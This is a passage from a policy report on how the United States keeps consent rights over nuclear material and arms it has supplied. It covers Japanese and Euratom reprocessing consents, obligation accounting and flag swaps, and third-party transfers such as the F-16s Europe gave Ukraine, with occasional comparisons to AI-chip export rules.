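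American officials treat Euratom as a single territory, so moving enriched uranium from Germany to a fuel factory in France is not a retransfer and needs no American approval. The new agreement also replaced those of Sweden and Finland, which had joined the European Union in 1995. Plutonium could now travel from La Hague to Sweden without leaving the territory, so the United States had given up the decision that made the Swedish consent acceptable to GAO.

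Suspending consent is harder under the Euratom agreement than under the Japanese one. The United States needs objective evidence of a serious threat to security or a significant increase in proliferation risk, arising from something as grave as a nuclear test by a member state without nuclear weapons, a material breach of safeguards, or war. Only the President can make the decision, after Cabinet-level consultations. He may not suspend consent over a disagreement about "fuel cycle choices", which rules out a general objection to reprocessing like Carter's. A suspension applies to Euratom's reprocessing and plutonium work "taken as a whole", so to stop one country's plant, the President would have to withdraw consent from every country in the Community. If his reasons fell short of the standard, Euratom could end the agreement.

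### Britain leaves

When Britain withdrew from Euratom along with the European Union, it became a third country outside the single territory, and shipments across the Channel that had never needed American consent became retransfers. A law-firm article published on JD Supra before the withdrawal gives examples. British companies sent uranium to France or Germany for enrichment, and enriched uranium to France to be made into fuel. After the withdrawal, these shipments would need US approval, as would American-obligated material travelling the other way.

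The lawyers thought a single request would take about 85 days, because government procedures allowed 70 days for a decision and the Federal Register notice added 15. The remedy was for the United States to put Britain on its list for Euratom, and the Euratom countries on a matching list under a new agreement with Britain. Adding a country to a list could also be slow. Switzerland's 123 agreement came into force in June 1998, but the procedure for adding Switzerland to the Euratom list was not complete until March 1999.

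Britain and the United States signed their new agreement in May 2018 and brought it into force on 31 December 2020. Neither the uranium nor the factories had become more dangerous in the meantime. An approval that depends on a boundary can lapse when politicians move the boundary, and the companies that rely on the approval may have no say.

### India's new plant

India got its consent on different terms. Unlike Japan, it has nuclear weapons, has never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty and keeps some facilities closed to inspectors. Congress waived some of the Atomic Energy Act's requirements for India in 2006, and the 123 agreement came into force in December 2008.

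The US-India agreement allows India to reprocess American-supplied fuel and other material produced with American supplies, but India must first build a new national reprocessing plant and operate it under IAEA safeguards. A separate plant makes it easier to keep the supplied fuel away from the weapons programme. In July 2010 the two governments signed a subsequent arrangement with operating procedures for two such plants. Kerr and Nikitin explain that American officials may inspect physical security at these plants and receive information about it.

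Congress had 30 days of continuous session to reject the arrangement by joint resolution and did not. If India wants to reprocess fuel from American-supplied reactors at any further plant, the two governments must submit another arrangement to Congress. India therefore has long-term consent, as Japan does, but cannot extend it to a third plant by letter. The United States kept the power to decide whether to approve plants not yet designed, which GAO had most worried about losing.

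### How long the consents last

GAO doubted that anyone could predict thirty years ahead, and several of these agreements will last longer than that. The dates in the table are from Kerr and Nikitin.

| Partner | Current agreement in force | First term ends | What happens then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | July 1988 | July 2018 | Continues until one side ends it |
| Euratom | April 1996 | April 2026 | Renews every five years |
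| India | December 2008 | December 2048 | Renews every ten years |
| South Korea | November 2015 | November 2035 | Renews every five years |
| Norway | January 2017 | January 2047 | Needs a new agreement |
| Britain | December 2020 | December 2050 | Needs a new agreement |

A new agreement has to go before Congress, but an automatic renewal does not. Japan's implementing agreement lasts as long as the main agreement, so a consent that Congress reviewed as a thirty-year measure now has no end date.

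The Euratom agreement's first term ended on 12 April 2026. To terminate the agreement on that date, either side had to give six months' notice, by October 2025. Kerr and Nikitin still listed the agreement and its automatic renewals in September 2026 and mentioned no termination, so it appears to have renewed until April 2031.

Notice of termination would not have ended the reprocessing consent at once in any case. Under Euratom's published text, the duties on safeguards, peaceful use, physical protection and retransfers survive termination. The two sides must then negotiate what else should continue, including the reprocessing consent. If they cannot agree, some questions go to arbitration, and the whole agreement stays in force until the arbitrators decide.

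South Korea's agreement has a shorter first term of twenty years. Any reprocessing plant South Korea built now would be too new for the weaker test in Section 131, so the Secretaries of Energy and State would have to apply the stricter test before approving the reprocessing of American-obligated fuel there. GAO reads the Act as requiring this even if the approval were part of a new 123 agreement.

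### Predictability against control

Buyers want consent in advance because they may otherwise have to satisfy a policy made after they signed their contract, as the Spanish utility did in the 1980 case. A country that builds its own reprocessing plant takes a much larger risk, because it must pay for the plant years before the first fuel arrives. Congress also had a commercial interest, since one aim of the 1978 Act was to confirm that the United States was a reliable supplier. A customer that finds American conditions too uncertain may buy its next reactor or fuel load elsewhere, outside American control.

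GAO accepted that Japan needed predictable terms and proposed a compromise based on Section 131. The two governments would write the conditions for reprocessing into the agreement, and the United States would then decide each request quickly. Congress would still see every case. But the Act says only that officials "will attempt to expedite" such requests. The compromise would have removed much of the delay, but the main uncertainty for utilities, whether the United States would approve a request, would have remained.

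Greenberg concludes that the United States now has "little control over the back end of the fuel cycle", the stage that begins when fuel leaves the reactor, particularly in Japan and Euratom. Its remaining powers there are useful but limited. It receives notice of new plants and, in Japan's case, of plutonium shipments, helps to shape inspections at Japanese plants, controls what leaves the approved territory, and can intervene in an emergency. It can no longer refuse an ordinary request because circumstances have changed or a new administration sees the risks differently. Under both agreements, the right to approve reprocessing has become much more like a simple promise by the buyer, and the United States must show that something has gone badly wrong to intervene.

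The Nordic and Indian agreements suggest that this loss was avoidable. Sweden could plan its shipments for thirty years while the United States still decided what happened to the plutonium. India knows the terms for two plants, and Congress can still review any third. In each case the supplier approved the routine steps and withheld approval of a later, riskier one. BIS faces a similar choice when it approves data-center operators in advance.

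Greenberg's suggestion that any administration could still return to case-by-case review holds for new agreements, but Japan and Euratom already have consents that the President is not entitled to suspend just because American policy has changed. To withdraw either partner's consents, he would need that partner's agreement or would have to end the whole cooperation agreement. The United States can now end its agreement with Japan, because the first thirty years are over, but it cannot end the Euratom agreement by notice before 2031.

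## How US consent follows nuclear material through mixing, swaps and new products

The consents the United States gave Japan and Euratom cover only material under American conditions, so somebody has to know which material that is. A Japanese utility might buy uranium in Australia, then have it converted to a gas in Canada, enriched in France, made into fuel in Japan and reprocessed in Britain. Australia's Department of Foreign Affairs and Trade (DFAT) gives this as an ordinary route in *The International Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. Few countries have plants for the early steps; the World Nuclear Association (2015), an industry body, counted five with conversion plants and seven with commercial enrichment. These plants routinely mix uranium from many sources, so nobody can pick out the American atoms afterwards.

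Governments therefore track quantities of obligated material, which is nuclear material they record as subject to a supplier's conditions. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011) defines US-obligated material to include what the United States has exported and any plutonium or enriched uranium that foreigners produce with American material or in American reactors. The "obligated" label, which people in the trade call a flag, exists only in the accounts.

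Uranium can be subject to two countries' supply agreements at once. If an American plant enriches Australian uranium, the product becomes US-obligated and stays Australian-obligated, so its owner has to satisfy both agreements. According to DFAT's *Safeguards on Australian Uranium Exports*, part of an annual report for 2000–2001, a significant proportion of Australia's obligated material was in this position.

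### Equivalence and proportionality

Two accounting rules determine how much of a mixture is obligated. Under the rule of equivalence, when obligated uranium is mixed with other uranium and can no longer be told apart, an equal quantity of the mixture counts as obligated. This substitute may not be of lower quality than the original. Otherwise a company could keep the enriched uranium free of conditions and give the supplier a consent right over the same weight of depleted uranium, the leftovers from enrichment.

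Under the rule of proportionality, when a plant processes a mixture of obligated and unobligated nuclear material, or a reactor irradiates it, the products are obligated in the same proportion as the mixture.

Suppose a fuel factory blends 12 tonnes of US-obligated enriched uranium with 8 tonnes that is not US-obligated, so the batch is 60 per cent US-obligated. It goes into a reactor that the United States did not supply. After some years, about one per cent of the uranium has become plutonium and about four per cent has undergone fission.

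| | Whole batch | US-obligated share (60 per cent) | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium in the fresh fuel | 20,000 kg | 12,000 kg | 8,000 kg |
| Uranium left in the spent fuel | 19,000 kg | 11,400 kg | 7,600 kg |
| Plutonium in the spent fuel | 200 kg | 120 kg | 80 kg |
| Material consumed | 800 kg | 480 kg | 320 kg |

The owner now needs American consent to reprocess any of the fuel, because no plant can dissolve only 60 per cent of the atoms in a fuel rod. Once a plant has separated the plutonium, the United States has consent rights over 120 kilograms of it, though neither rule identifies which 120 kilograms.

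Critics of uranium exports object that Australian atoms could still end up in a weapon under these rules. DFAT accepted that atoms cannot be identified by country of origin, but argued that the aim was to ensure that Australian-obligated material made no significant contribution to any military purpose. Even if a plant handled Australian uranium alongside uranium later withdrawn for military use, the Australian share would not increase the quantity or quality of the military material.

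That answer is fair for a single plant, but it doesn't address substitution, in which a country short of uranium could burn the imported supply in its power stations and save its own for weapons. In 2001, DFAT could reply that the nuclear-weapon states eligible for Australian uranium had stopped producing material for weapons. Australia's accounts now also list natural uranium in India, which has not announced that it has stopped.

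### Plutonium the supplier never shipped

If the reactor in the example were American, all 200 kilograms of plutonium would be US-obligated, even if all the fuel had come from Russia.

The guarantees in Section 123a differ in scope. The reprocessing guarantee covers any material "used in" an American-supplied reactor, so the owner would need American consent to reprocess the Russian fuel. The retransfer guarantee covers only what the United States supplied and the plutonium produced with it. Once a plant had separated the 19 tonnes of leftover Russian uranium from the plutonium, Section 123a would not require American consent to sell that uranium abroad, though a particular agreement might.

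Consent requirements can also come with know-how. If the United States transfers sensitive nuclear technology, the buyer must accept all the same conditions on any reactor or plutonium-producing plant it builds with that technology, even one with no American parts, and on any plutonium or enriched uranium it produces that way. BIS uses similar reasoning to claim authority over chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

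American plants have to respect foreign labels in the same way. In 2013 slides, the Energy Department noted that material may be obligated because of the equipment that processed or produced it. The NRC has a reporting code for uranium enriched at the LES plant in New Mexico, which uses European centrifuges, and further codes for uranium that already had an Australian or Canadian label when it went through the plant.

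This accounting depends on nuclear material being divisible and hard to duplicate. Proportionality can assign 120 of 200 kilograms to one supplier, but if 60 per cent of the chips in a cluster are American, no matching share of a model trained on it can be identified as American. The model's owner can also copy the whole model.

### Australia's published accounts

Australia requires its consent for retransfers, reprocessing and enrichment to 20 per cent or more. To support these rights, the Australian Safeguards and Non-Proliferation Office (ASNO) keeps an account for each partner and publishes a summary. The figures below are for 31 December 2023 and come from ASNO's 2023–24 annual report.

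| Australian-obligated material | Tonnes | Where it was |
|---|---|---|
| Depleted uranium | 150,546 | Eight jurisdictions, including China and Russia |
| Natural uranium | 38,483 | Eight, including India |
| Uranium in enrichment plants | 27,932 | China, EU, Japan, UK, US |
| Low-enriched uranium | 21,547 | Eleven, including Mexico and Ukraine |
| Irradiated plutonium | 232 | Ten, including Taiwan and Switzerland |
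| Separated plutonium | 11.1 | EU, Japan, UK |

Australia has no nuclear power stations and exports its uranium as concentrated ore, yet it has conditions on more than 240 tonnes of plutonium made abroad. The separated plutonium alone would be enough for nearly 1,400 bombs, at the IAEA's figure of 8 kilograms each. Most of the material under Australian conditions, by weight, is harmless by comparison, because enrichment leaves far more depleted uranium than enriched product, and under proportionality the conditions cover the depleted uranium too.

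ASNO compares its partners' figures with shipping documents and its own calculations of how much uranium the reactors consumed and how much plutonium they made, then settles any discrepancies. But most of the raw information still comes from the partners, and the public summary treats the European Union as one place.

Keeping these accounts becomes more expensive as the material accumulates. The total, nearly 239,000 tonnes, is about five times what it was when Australia began charging uranium producers for the work, according to ASNO's *Cost Recovery Implementation Statement*. The charge includes an allowance for future costs because ASNO must keep tracking uranium long after the mining company has been paid. In 2023 ASNO began developing a common reporting format with several partners as a step towards automating the work.

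### Swapping the labels

In an obligation swap, also called a flag swap, two owners exchange the obligations on their material without moving it. Suppose one utility has 10 tonnes of US-obligated uranium at a factory in Germany, and another has 10 tonnes of the same grade in Sweden with no US obligation. After the swap, the US conditions apply to the uranium in Sweden instead of the uranium in Germany, and the United States still has rights over 10 tonnes.

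Owners make swaps to save transport and paperwork. *Swaps in the International Fuel Market*, an industry paper from the World Nuclear Association, describes a "complex web of requirements and restrictions" and explains that a swap can keep a quantity of fuel from falling under several agreements at once.

A swap across a border can have the same effect as a shipment. In October 1986 the Energy Department consulted the NRC about a proposal by the Euratom Supply Agency to swap labels on American and Canadian material. Marvin Peterson of the NRC had no objection, but he called the exchange "the functional equivalent of a direct retransfer" from Euratom to Canada, so he thought the Energy Department should process it as a subsequent arrangement under Section 131, as it would a real retransfer. Otherwise two companies could have used a swap to avoid getting the American consent they needed for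 a shipment.

US facilities must also swap like for like. According to the NRC (2022), a facility licensed to hold uranium enriched up to 10 per cent would need government approval each time it reassigned an obligation between two classes of low-enriched uranium. Its request must give the proposed date, the quantities and the type of material. The Nuclear Materials Management and Safeguards System (NMMSS), a database run jointly by the NRC and the Energy Department, flags every swap involving a foreign facility as an error. According to the Energy Department, the flag is removed only after one of the two agencies has approved the swap.

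Australia usually permits swaps only within one country or within Euratom, and considers international ones case by case. When a parliamentary committee examined the practice, Australia had received one application for an international swap, and no such swap had taken place, according to the Parliament of Australia's *Obligation Exchanges*. The magazine Der Spiegel had alleged in 1988 that companies were swapping flags on Australian-obligated material, and opponents of uranium mining cited the allegation as evidence of weak safeguards.

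Until 1988, Euratom's safeguards office in Luxembourg routinely carried out swaps at companies' request. *The EURATOM Supply Agency* recounts that the agency began reviewing and discouraging swaps that year, and that it also restricted swaps of uranium from southern Africa.

Swaps can also commit a facility to more of a given material than it physically holds. In 2016 GAO audited exchanges at American facilities and found the tracking procedures generally reliable, but some facilities had carried such negative balances for long periods. This matters partly because the United States uses some low-enriched uranium to maintain its nuclear weapons, and it has promised its suppliers to use obligated uranium only for peaceful purposes. GAO warned that if the records overstate the unobligated stock, the United States could break one of its agreements.

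### How much the United States could account for

Between September 2010 and June 2011, GAO examined whether the US government knew where its obligated material was. Auditors read all 27 cooperation agreements then in force, analysed the NMMSS records and visited four countries that held American material. They also asked several offices at the Energy Department and the NRC for a current inventory but never received one. The published report summarises a classified version.

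The officials who ran NMMSS told GAO that the database recorded exports accurately but could not show what remained abroad, because nobody supplied data on how much fuel had burned up or how much plutonium had formed. They suggested that the Global Threat Reduction Initiative, the Energy Department programme that brings vulnerable uranium home, had good data, but its officials replied that keeping an inventory was not the programme's job.

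The United States could request inventories from its partners under most of the agreements, but it had not done so systematically. It compared accounts each year with only five partners and received figures for individual facilities from only one. The annual report for Japan was 69 pages long, while the one for Euratom was a single page that gave one total for all 27 member states. An official assessment in 1995 had estimated that Europe and Japan planned to separate 250 tons of US-obligated plutonium over the next 10 to 20 years. GAO concluded that the United States could not identify which European countries or plants held such material.

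In 1992 Congress had already required the NRC to report where past exports of highly enriched uranium were and how foreign users had used them. The NRC, which had 90 days to report, estimated that 17,500 kilograms remained overseas and verified the location of 1,160, under 7 per cent. Its estimates matched the partners' in 22 cases and differed in 6, and in another 8 the partners did not answer in time. Because the 22 matches covered so little uranium, they were probably mostly for smaller holdings.

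The other 93 per cent was unverified, though not necessarily missing. By 2011 the Threat Reduction programme believed that more than 10,000 kilograms was in reactor fuel in Germany, France and Japan and adequately protected. But officials had never updated the 1993 report or reconciled the various lists.

The agreements also gave the United States no right to inspect the security of its material, so it needed the partner's permission for every visit. American teams made 55 visits from 1994 to 2010 and found that sites met international guidelines only about half the time. After 13 of 21 visits on which a site fell short, the teams took five years or more to return.

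GAO recommended reconciling records with every partner each year, facility by facility for weapon-usable material, and including a right of access in new agreements. The Energy Department, the State Department and the NRC generally disagreed. They called comprehensive tracking impractical and unwarranted, relied on IAEA safeguards to account for the material and feared that demanding access would hamper sensitive relationships. Energy officials also pointed out that reporting would have to be mutual, so the United States would have to report on hundreds of facilities holding Australian material in exchange for Australia's reports on a few holding American material.

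IAEA safeguards are a poor substitute for obligation accounts, despite the burden of keeping those accounts. The agency's inspectors do not record which supplier's conditions apply to the material they check, and they keep their findings confidential unless the parties agree otherwise. If a partner sent US-obligated plutonium to another inspected country without asking Washington, the accounts that inspectors check could still balance in both countries. GAO wrote that without an inventory nobody could know whether the United States was fully exercising its approval rights.

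### What the agencies did next

The Energy Department completed an initial inventory of American highly enriched uranium overseas in June 2013, and its representatives told GAO that they did so in response to the audit. When GAO returned to the matter in a later report, the agencies had still not completed an inventory of plutonium and still considered one impractical. By June 2017, Energy officials had begun to reconcile the plutonium figures and expected the work to take some years.

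In 2012 the agencies adopted a formal method for choosing sites for security visits. GAO's follow-up notes record that by 2014 American teams had visited all the sites with the most sensitive quantities "to the extent practicable given access concerns". But in September 2015 *Fed Agencies Fail To Visit 11 Foreign Sites Hosting U.S. Nuclear Material* (Bradley and Tabirian, 2015) reported a new GAO finding that American teams had not made a security visit to 11 sites in more than 20 years. The sites held over 3,500 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, and the Energy Department gave political obstacles to access as one reason for the lack of visits.

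The agencies did not adopt GAO's more demanding proposals. By September 2016 they had not set up annual reporting by facility or a central database of American material abroad, and Congress had not acted on access rights. In August 2015 the State Department told GAO that it had not sought these rights because it did not believe partner countries would accept them.

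## Third-party transfer of US arms, and the F-16s Europe gave Ukraine

Fighter aircraft have serial numbers, so officials can identify a country's American aircraft without the rules of equivalence and proportionality used for nuclear material. *End Use Monitoring*, a chapter of the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) manual for government-to-government arms sales, requires American officers stationed abroad to inspect the most sensitive weapons at least once a year and check each serial number. Deciding what counts as a transfer of arms is harder than identifying them.

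### Title, possession and use

Section 3 of the AECA requires a foreign government to make certain promises before the United States can sell or lease it a weapon. Without the President's consent, the government may not transfer title or possession to anyone other than its own officers, employees or agents. It also may not use the weapon, or let anyone else use it, for purposes other than those for which the United States supplied it. It must also guard the weapon about as well as the United States would.

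The promise about title and possession limits who may receive the weapon, and the promise about use limits its purpose. Suppose a government has a foreign company's pilots help defend the country by flying its American aircraft from its own air base, and takes the aircraft back each evening. The government has kept title and, arguably, possession. It has not clearly broken its promise about use either, because the United States sold the aircraft for the country's defense.

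Congress went further in the penalty provisions later in Section 3, under which a country commits a violation by "permitting any use" of a weapon by an outsider without the President's consent, whatever the purpose. But the penalty applies only to a substantial violation of an agreement, and Section 3 does not require sales agreements to ban all use by outsiders. Only the separate law on military aid requires that ban, for countries that receive weapons as gifts. A buyer could therefore argue that it never promised to prevent all use by outsiders. Congress probably meant the promise about possession to cover such loans, since otherwise the words about "any use" would rarely apply to a sale.

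Section 3 also penalises lending weapons less severely than misusing them, especially for wealthy governments that can pay cash. A country that lets outsiders use its weapons can lose American credits and loan guarantees, but it loses the right to buy for cash only if it uses weapons for an unauthorised purpose. That kind of breach was at issue when the United States suspended shipments of cluster munitions to Israel in 1982.

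In a rental, the customer gets the use of the goods while the owner keeps title and possession, so a consent right that covered only title and possession would not apply.

The State Department reads the exception for agents narrowly. According to DSCA, "agent" means only a freight forwarder. A private company that repairs aircraft for a defence ministry is therefore not an agent, and the ministry needs US consent before handing it an aircraft. There may be an exception for a contractor that the US government has hired to support the sale and named in the sales agreement.

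A government can also need permission to change a weapon's end use, even if it keeps the weapon. Such changes include putting an old tank in a museum, converting a military vehicle to commercial use and scrapping a missile. Taking parts from one aircraft to repair something else also counts as disposal if the parts leave the ministry's control or no longer serve national defence.

### The test for consent

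The President may consent to a transfer only if the United States would make that transfer itself, so a government that the United States has refused cannot get the same weapon from a friendlier neighbour.

The test depends on what the United States would do, so American officials can approve a transfer before the country has sent anything similar itself. Consent therefore also depends heavily on current policy. When GAO examined plutonium shipments, it could look for an estimate of how quickly a country could make a bomb. The arms test involves no comparable technical finding, so an auditor would find it hard to prove that an administration had applied it wrongly.

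For significant weapons, Section 3 also requires either that the owner disable the weapon before transferring it or that the new recipient promise in writing not to pass it on without American consent. The United States therefore keeps its right of consent each time a working weapon changes hands.

State Department officials also judge each request under a presidential policy on conventional arms transfers. The version that Kaidanow described in 2017 listed 13 considerations, including how well the recipient would protect the technology, whether it might pass the weapon on without permission, and whether it could buy something comparable from another supplier. Presidents revise this policy often. An executive order has since directed officials to bring back the first Trump administration's 2018 version, as part of an effort to speed up arms sales (Congressional Research Service, 2025).

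### When Congress gets a say

The President must certify larger transfers to Congress and then wait before approving them. The thresholds for certification depend on the recipient and on whether the item is "major defense equipment", a legal category for weapons that are expensive to develop or produce.

| New recipient | Threshold for major defense equipment | Threshold for other arms and services | Waiting period |
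|---|---|---|---|
| A NATO member, Australia, Israel, Japan, New Zealand or South Korea | $25 million | $100 million | 15 days |
| Any other country | $14 million | $50 million | 30 days |

If the US government sold the arms, a transfer to NATO as an organisation has the 15-day wait but falls under the lower thresholds. Those thresholds also apply to a transfer to an allied country if approving it would open up sales to countries outside the allied group. DSCA's manual gives a 30-day wait for every recipient, although the statute sets 15 days for allies.

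Officials value a weapon at its original cost, without adjusting for inflation. In 1975 the United States offered the F-16 to four European countries for at most about $6.1 million each. At that price, two aircraft transferred to a country outside the allied group would total $12.2 million and need no certification, while three would total $18.3 million and need one. A single new F-16 now costs several times that total.

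Congress can stop a transfer by passing a joint resolution during the waiting period. The AECA gives this resolution priority in both houses, so members who object can get it considered more easily than a resolution against a plutonium shipment. But the President can veto it, or skip the waiting period by declaring an emergency and explaining why the transfer cannot wait. Temporary transfers for repair need no certification, and neither does ordinary maintenance that does not improve the weapon.

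### How a government asks

The Pentagon reviews proposed transfers, but only the State and Commerce Departments can approve them (Defense Security Cooperation University, 2024). To transfer arms acquired through a government sale or as aid, the owner applies to the State Department's Office of Regional Security and Arms Transfers.

The application has 15 items. The owner must describe the weapons, say when and how it got them and what they cost, explain why it wants to transfer them, and name the recipient and the intended use. It must also say whether the recipient already has the same weapon, which affects how much technology the transfer would reveal.

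The recipient then has to give assurances about use, security and further transfers. An official who can bind the whole government, usually someone in the foreign ministry, must sign them. The terms are generally not negotiable, and the State Department will not consider a request without signed assurances. If the recipient is a private company, both the company and the government with legal authority over it must sign.

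When the weapons were originally a gift, the United States can also claim most of the money from selling them. Suppose it gave a country vehicles worth $8 million, and the country spent another $2 million on improving them. If the country sells them for $5.5 million and the sale costs $0.5 million to arrange, it owes the United States its original share of the value:

(5.5 − 0.5) × 8 ÷ (8 + 2) = $4 million

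A country that signs blanket assurances in advance does not have to sign new ones each time it receives American arms from another government, but the government transferring the arms still needs US consent for the transfer.

The United States can also consent to transfers in advance when one country buys arms on behalf of several. According to DSCA's *Step-By-Step Process for Receiving a Blanket Retransfer Authorization*, the lead buyer submits the sales agreement and assurances from every participating country, including those not yet buying anything. The State Department can then approve all the transfers in one action. This consent is much narrower than what Japan received for reprocessing, because officials know the recipients and can read the agreement before approving the transfers.

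### Commercial sales and the non-transfer certificate

For weapons bought directly from an American company, the consent right comes from the ITAR. The export licence names the country, the end user and the end use. Anyone who wants to change one of these later needs written approval from the State Department's Directorate of Defense Trade Controls. The rule covers re-exports and retransfers within the same country, including temporary transfers to a third party, such as a loan to another company.

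The exporter must also obtain a non-transfer and use certificate (form DSP-83) for classified items and those the regulations call significant military equipment. By signing it, the foreign buyer and the end user promise not to re-export or resell the item, or otherwise dispose of it outside the named country. The State Department can require the buyer's government to sign as well. A reseller of AI chips may never have made an explicit promise like the buyer's.

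The ITAR have no minimum-content exemption, unlike the chip rules, which exclude many foreign products with only a small share of American content. An American component on the State Department's munitions list stays controlled after a foreign manufacturer builds it into something else. In 2018 this rule held up a French sale of SCALP cruise missiles to Egypt because the missile contained an American part. The French defence minister, Florence Parly, told her parliament that France would try to reduce its dependence on such components.

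Section 3 makes an exception for certain American components inside a foreign government's own weapons. The government needs no prior consent to pass them on to a NATO government or one of the five allies in the table, provided they are not significant military equipment or sensitive missile technology. It must report the transfer within 30 days. The ITAR contain a similar exemption for commercial sales. Egypt would not have qualified under either exemption. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Transfer of Defense Articles*, the State Department can also give a broad authorisation that replaces many separate licences for some large weapons that American companies build with foreign partners.

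### Services and leases

Arms law also applies to some transactions in which no weapon is transferred. Under the ITAR, an American who helps a foreigner to design, repair, operate or use a weapon provides a "defense service" and needs the State Department's approval, usually through a technical assistance agreement that describes the work and names the parties. This holds even if the help takes place in the United States and the foreigner takes home only knowledge.

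A rule of this kind could apply to a service supplied over a network more easily than a rule about shipments could. But it covers only help with military items, and only people and companies under American jurisdiction. When a Danish instructor teaches a Ukrainian pilot, Denmark provides the service, and the United States has a say because Denmark promised not to pass on American aircraft, training or technical data without US consent.

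The United States also leases weapons from its own stocks. Kaidanow told Congress that, under Section 61 of the AECA, officials must find compelling foreign policy and security reasons for leasing an item instead of selling it. The lease must have a fixed term of no more than five years. The foreign government pays the costs, including the price of a replacement if it loses or destroys the item.

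A country that leases a weapon makes the same Section 3 promises as a buyer, but the President can end the lease and demand the weapon back at any time. The US government does not have to prove a breach first, as it usually would before punishing a buyer, but it still has to recover the weapon from another country. A data-center operator is in a stronger position because it can disconnect the customer. However, the AECA's leasing rules would not give the US government that power when the operator is a foreign company that owns its chips.

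### From an American refusal to an American promise

Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Belgium chose the F-16 together in 1975. Factories in the Netherlands and Belgium assembled most of their aircraft, but the four governments still needed American consent to give them away. When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, all four were replacing their F-16s with F-35s, so they had aircraft to spare.

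Ukraine asked for F-16s throughout the first year of the war. On 30 January 2023, a reporter asked President Biden whether the United States would send them, and he answered, "No." His refusal also constrained the Europeans, because under Section 3 he could not lawfully consent to a Danish transfer of an aircraft that the United States would not supply.

Biden changed the policy in May, when he told other leaders at the G7 summit in Hiroshima that the United States would support training Ukrainian pilots on F-16s. His officials said the allies would decide later who would provide aircraft, and the United States did not have to promise any of its own.

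In August 2023, Secretary of State Antony Blinken wrote to the Danish and Dutch foreign ministers to support both the training and the transfer of aircraft. He assured them that the United States would expedite their requests so that Ukraine could have the F-16s once its first pilots had finished training. This was a promise to approve, much like the compromise GAO had once proposed for Japanese reprocessing. It let the Europeans plan and announce the transfers before the United States made its formal decision.

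Denmark and the Netherlands announced their donations on 20 August, during a visit by President Zelensky. Denmark promised 19 aircraft in three batches, the first around the New Year. The Netherlands had 42 F-16s left but did not yet say how many it would give. Norway also promised F-16s four days later, without giving a number.

Ukrainian pilots trained on Danish F-16s at Skrydstrup, an air base in Denmark. The Danish air force kept title and possession while people who were not its officers, employees or agents used the aircraft, in effect borrowing them by the hour. American support for the training therefore mattered, as did American consent to the later gift of aircraft, even though the pilots took away only what they had learned.

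### From the promise to delivery

The formal transfers had to go through the ordinary procedure. Ukraine is outside NATO, so the lower thresholds applied, and Denmark's 19 aircraft would have exceeded them even at 1975 prices, at which they would have been worth about $116 million. The US can consent to a transfer of that size only after certifying it to Congress and waiting 30 days, unless the President declares an emergency.

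Denmark's first delivery slipped by several months. In December 2023 the Dutch government began preparing 18 aircraft, a number it later raised to 24. It said delivery would depend on an export permit and on whether Ukraine had trained staff and suitable airfields. The Dutch defence minister, Kajsa Ollongren, reported on 1 July 2024 that the permit had been issued. On 10 July the American, Danish and Dutch leaders announced that the transfer was under way, and Norway said it would give six aircraft. Zelensky showed the first F-16s in Ukraine on 4 August. The Netherlands delivered the last of its 24 in May 2025.

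The need for American consent probably explains little of the nearly year-long delay between Blinken's letter and Zelensky's announcement. Pilots had to learn a new aircraft, and in some cases English, and Ukraine needed mechanics, spare parts and runways. American control delayed the project more before the letter, when Biden was still refusing to supply the F-16 and the Europeans had little reason to prepare a request.

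### Missiles from the Baltic states

In January 2022, as Russian troops massed on Ukraine's border, the State Department approved another set of transfers much faster. Estonia wanted to send Javelin anti-tank missiles, and Latvia and Lithuania offered Stinger anti-aircraft missiles. Estonian officials had discussed their plan publicly around the end of December. The three countries had American permission by about 20 January and announced the donations together on the 21st. Lithuania's Stingers reached Ukraine on 13 February and Estonia's first Javelins a few days later, before the invasion began.

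The legal test was much easier to meet than for the F-16s. The United States had been supplying Javelins to Ukraine since 2018, so it plainly would transfer them. It had not yet sent Stingers, but did so within weeks. Soldiers can also learn to fire either missile in days, so approval led almost directly to delivery. The whole process took less than the 60 days that Section 131 normally allows just for writing a proliferation assessment.

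That winter Estonia was also waiting for permission to send Ukraine some old howitzers. They had belonged to the East German army, and Finland had acquired them from Germany after reunification and then sold them to Estonia. Germany still had a right to approve the transfer, and did not agree until 26 February 2022, two days after the invasion. By then the American missiles from Estonia were already in Ukraine.

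### Switzerland refuses

At the same time, Denmark wanted to give Ukraine armoured vehicles made in Switzerland, but the Swiss government refused. Switzerland also refused requests from Spain and the Netherlands, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland eases arms export rules as its industry is shunned by Europe*. In the best-known case, Germany asked twice in 2022 for permission to send Ukraine 12,400 rounds of ammunition it had bought decades earlier, and Switzerland refused both times. The rounds were for the Gepard, a German anti-aircraft tank that Ukraine was using against drones and cruise missiles.

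Switzerland's consent right rested on a signed promise by the foreign government not to re-export the goods. The old Article 18 of the War Materiel Act required this promise and, as a rule, allowed exports only to a foreign government or a company working for one. The Swiss Parliament's *Kriegsmaterialgesetz (Aufnahme einer Abweichungskompetenz für den Bundesrat). Änderung* (2025) prints the old article beside the proposed new text. Swiss law also prohibited exports to countries at war, and the government applied this prohibition to re-exports.

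In response to the Swiss refusal, the Netherlands stopped buying Swiss weapons and Germany excluded Swiss manufacturers from bidding for a large order. In February 2023 the German company Rheinmetall agreed to make 300,000 new rounds for the Gepard, about 24 times the quantity Switzerland had blocked. The refusal delayed the supply of ammunition to Ukraine but could not prevent it, and the dispute left Germany less dependent on Swiss factories.

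The cost of the refusals to Swiss industry is harder to measure. Arms exports fell by 27 per cent, or 258 million francs, in 2023 and by another 5 per cent in 2024, but the end of a 194-million-franc contract to supply Qatar with air defences for the World Cup could explain as much as three-quarters of the 2023 fall. The lost bids are better evidence than the export totals, because foreign governments directly linked them to the re-export rules. Revill reported for Reuters that a supporter of reform said in parliament, "our neighbouring countries no longer buy from us".

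Switzerland was also poorly placed to impose strict conditions. *Swiss voters approve easing arms export rules for Western partners* (Keaten, 2026) cites Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures that rank Switzerland twentieth among the world's arms suppliers over the previous five years and put the United States' share of global exports at 42 per cent. An army that dislikes Swiss conditions can have its ammunition made at home, but a European air force has few places other than the United States to buy an advanced fighter.

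### Why the Swiss had a case

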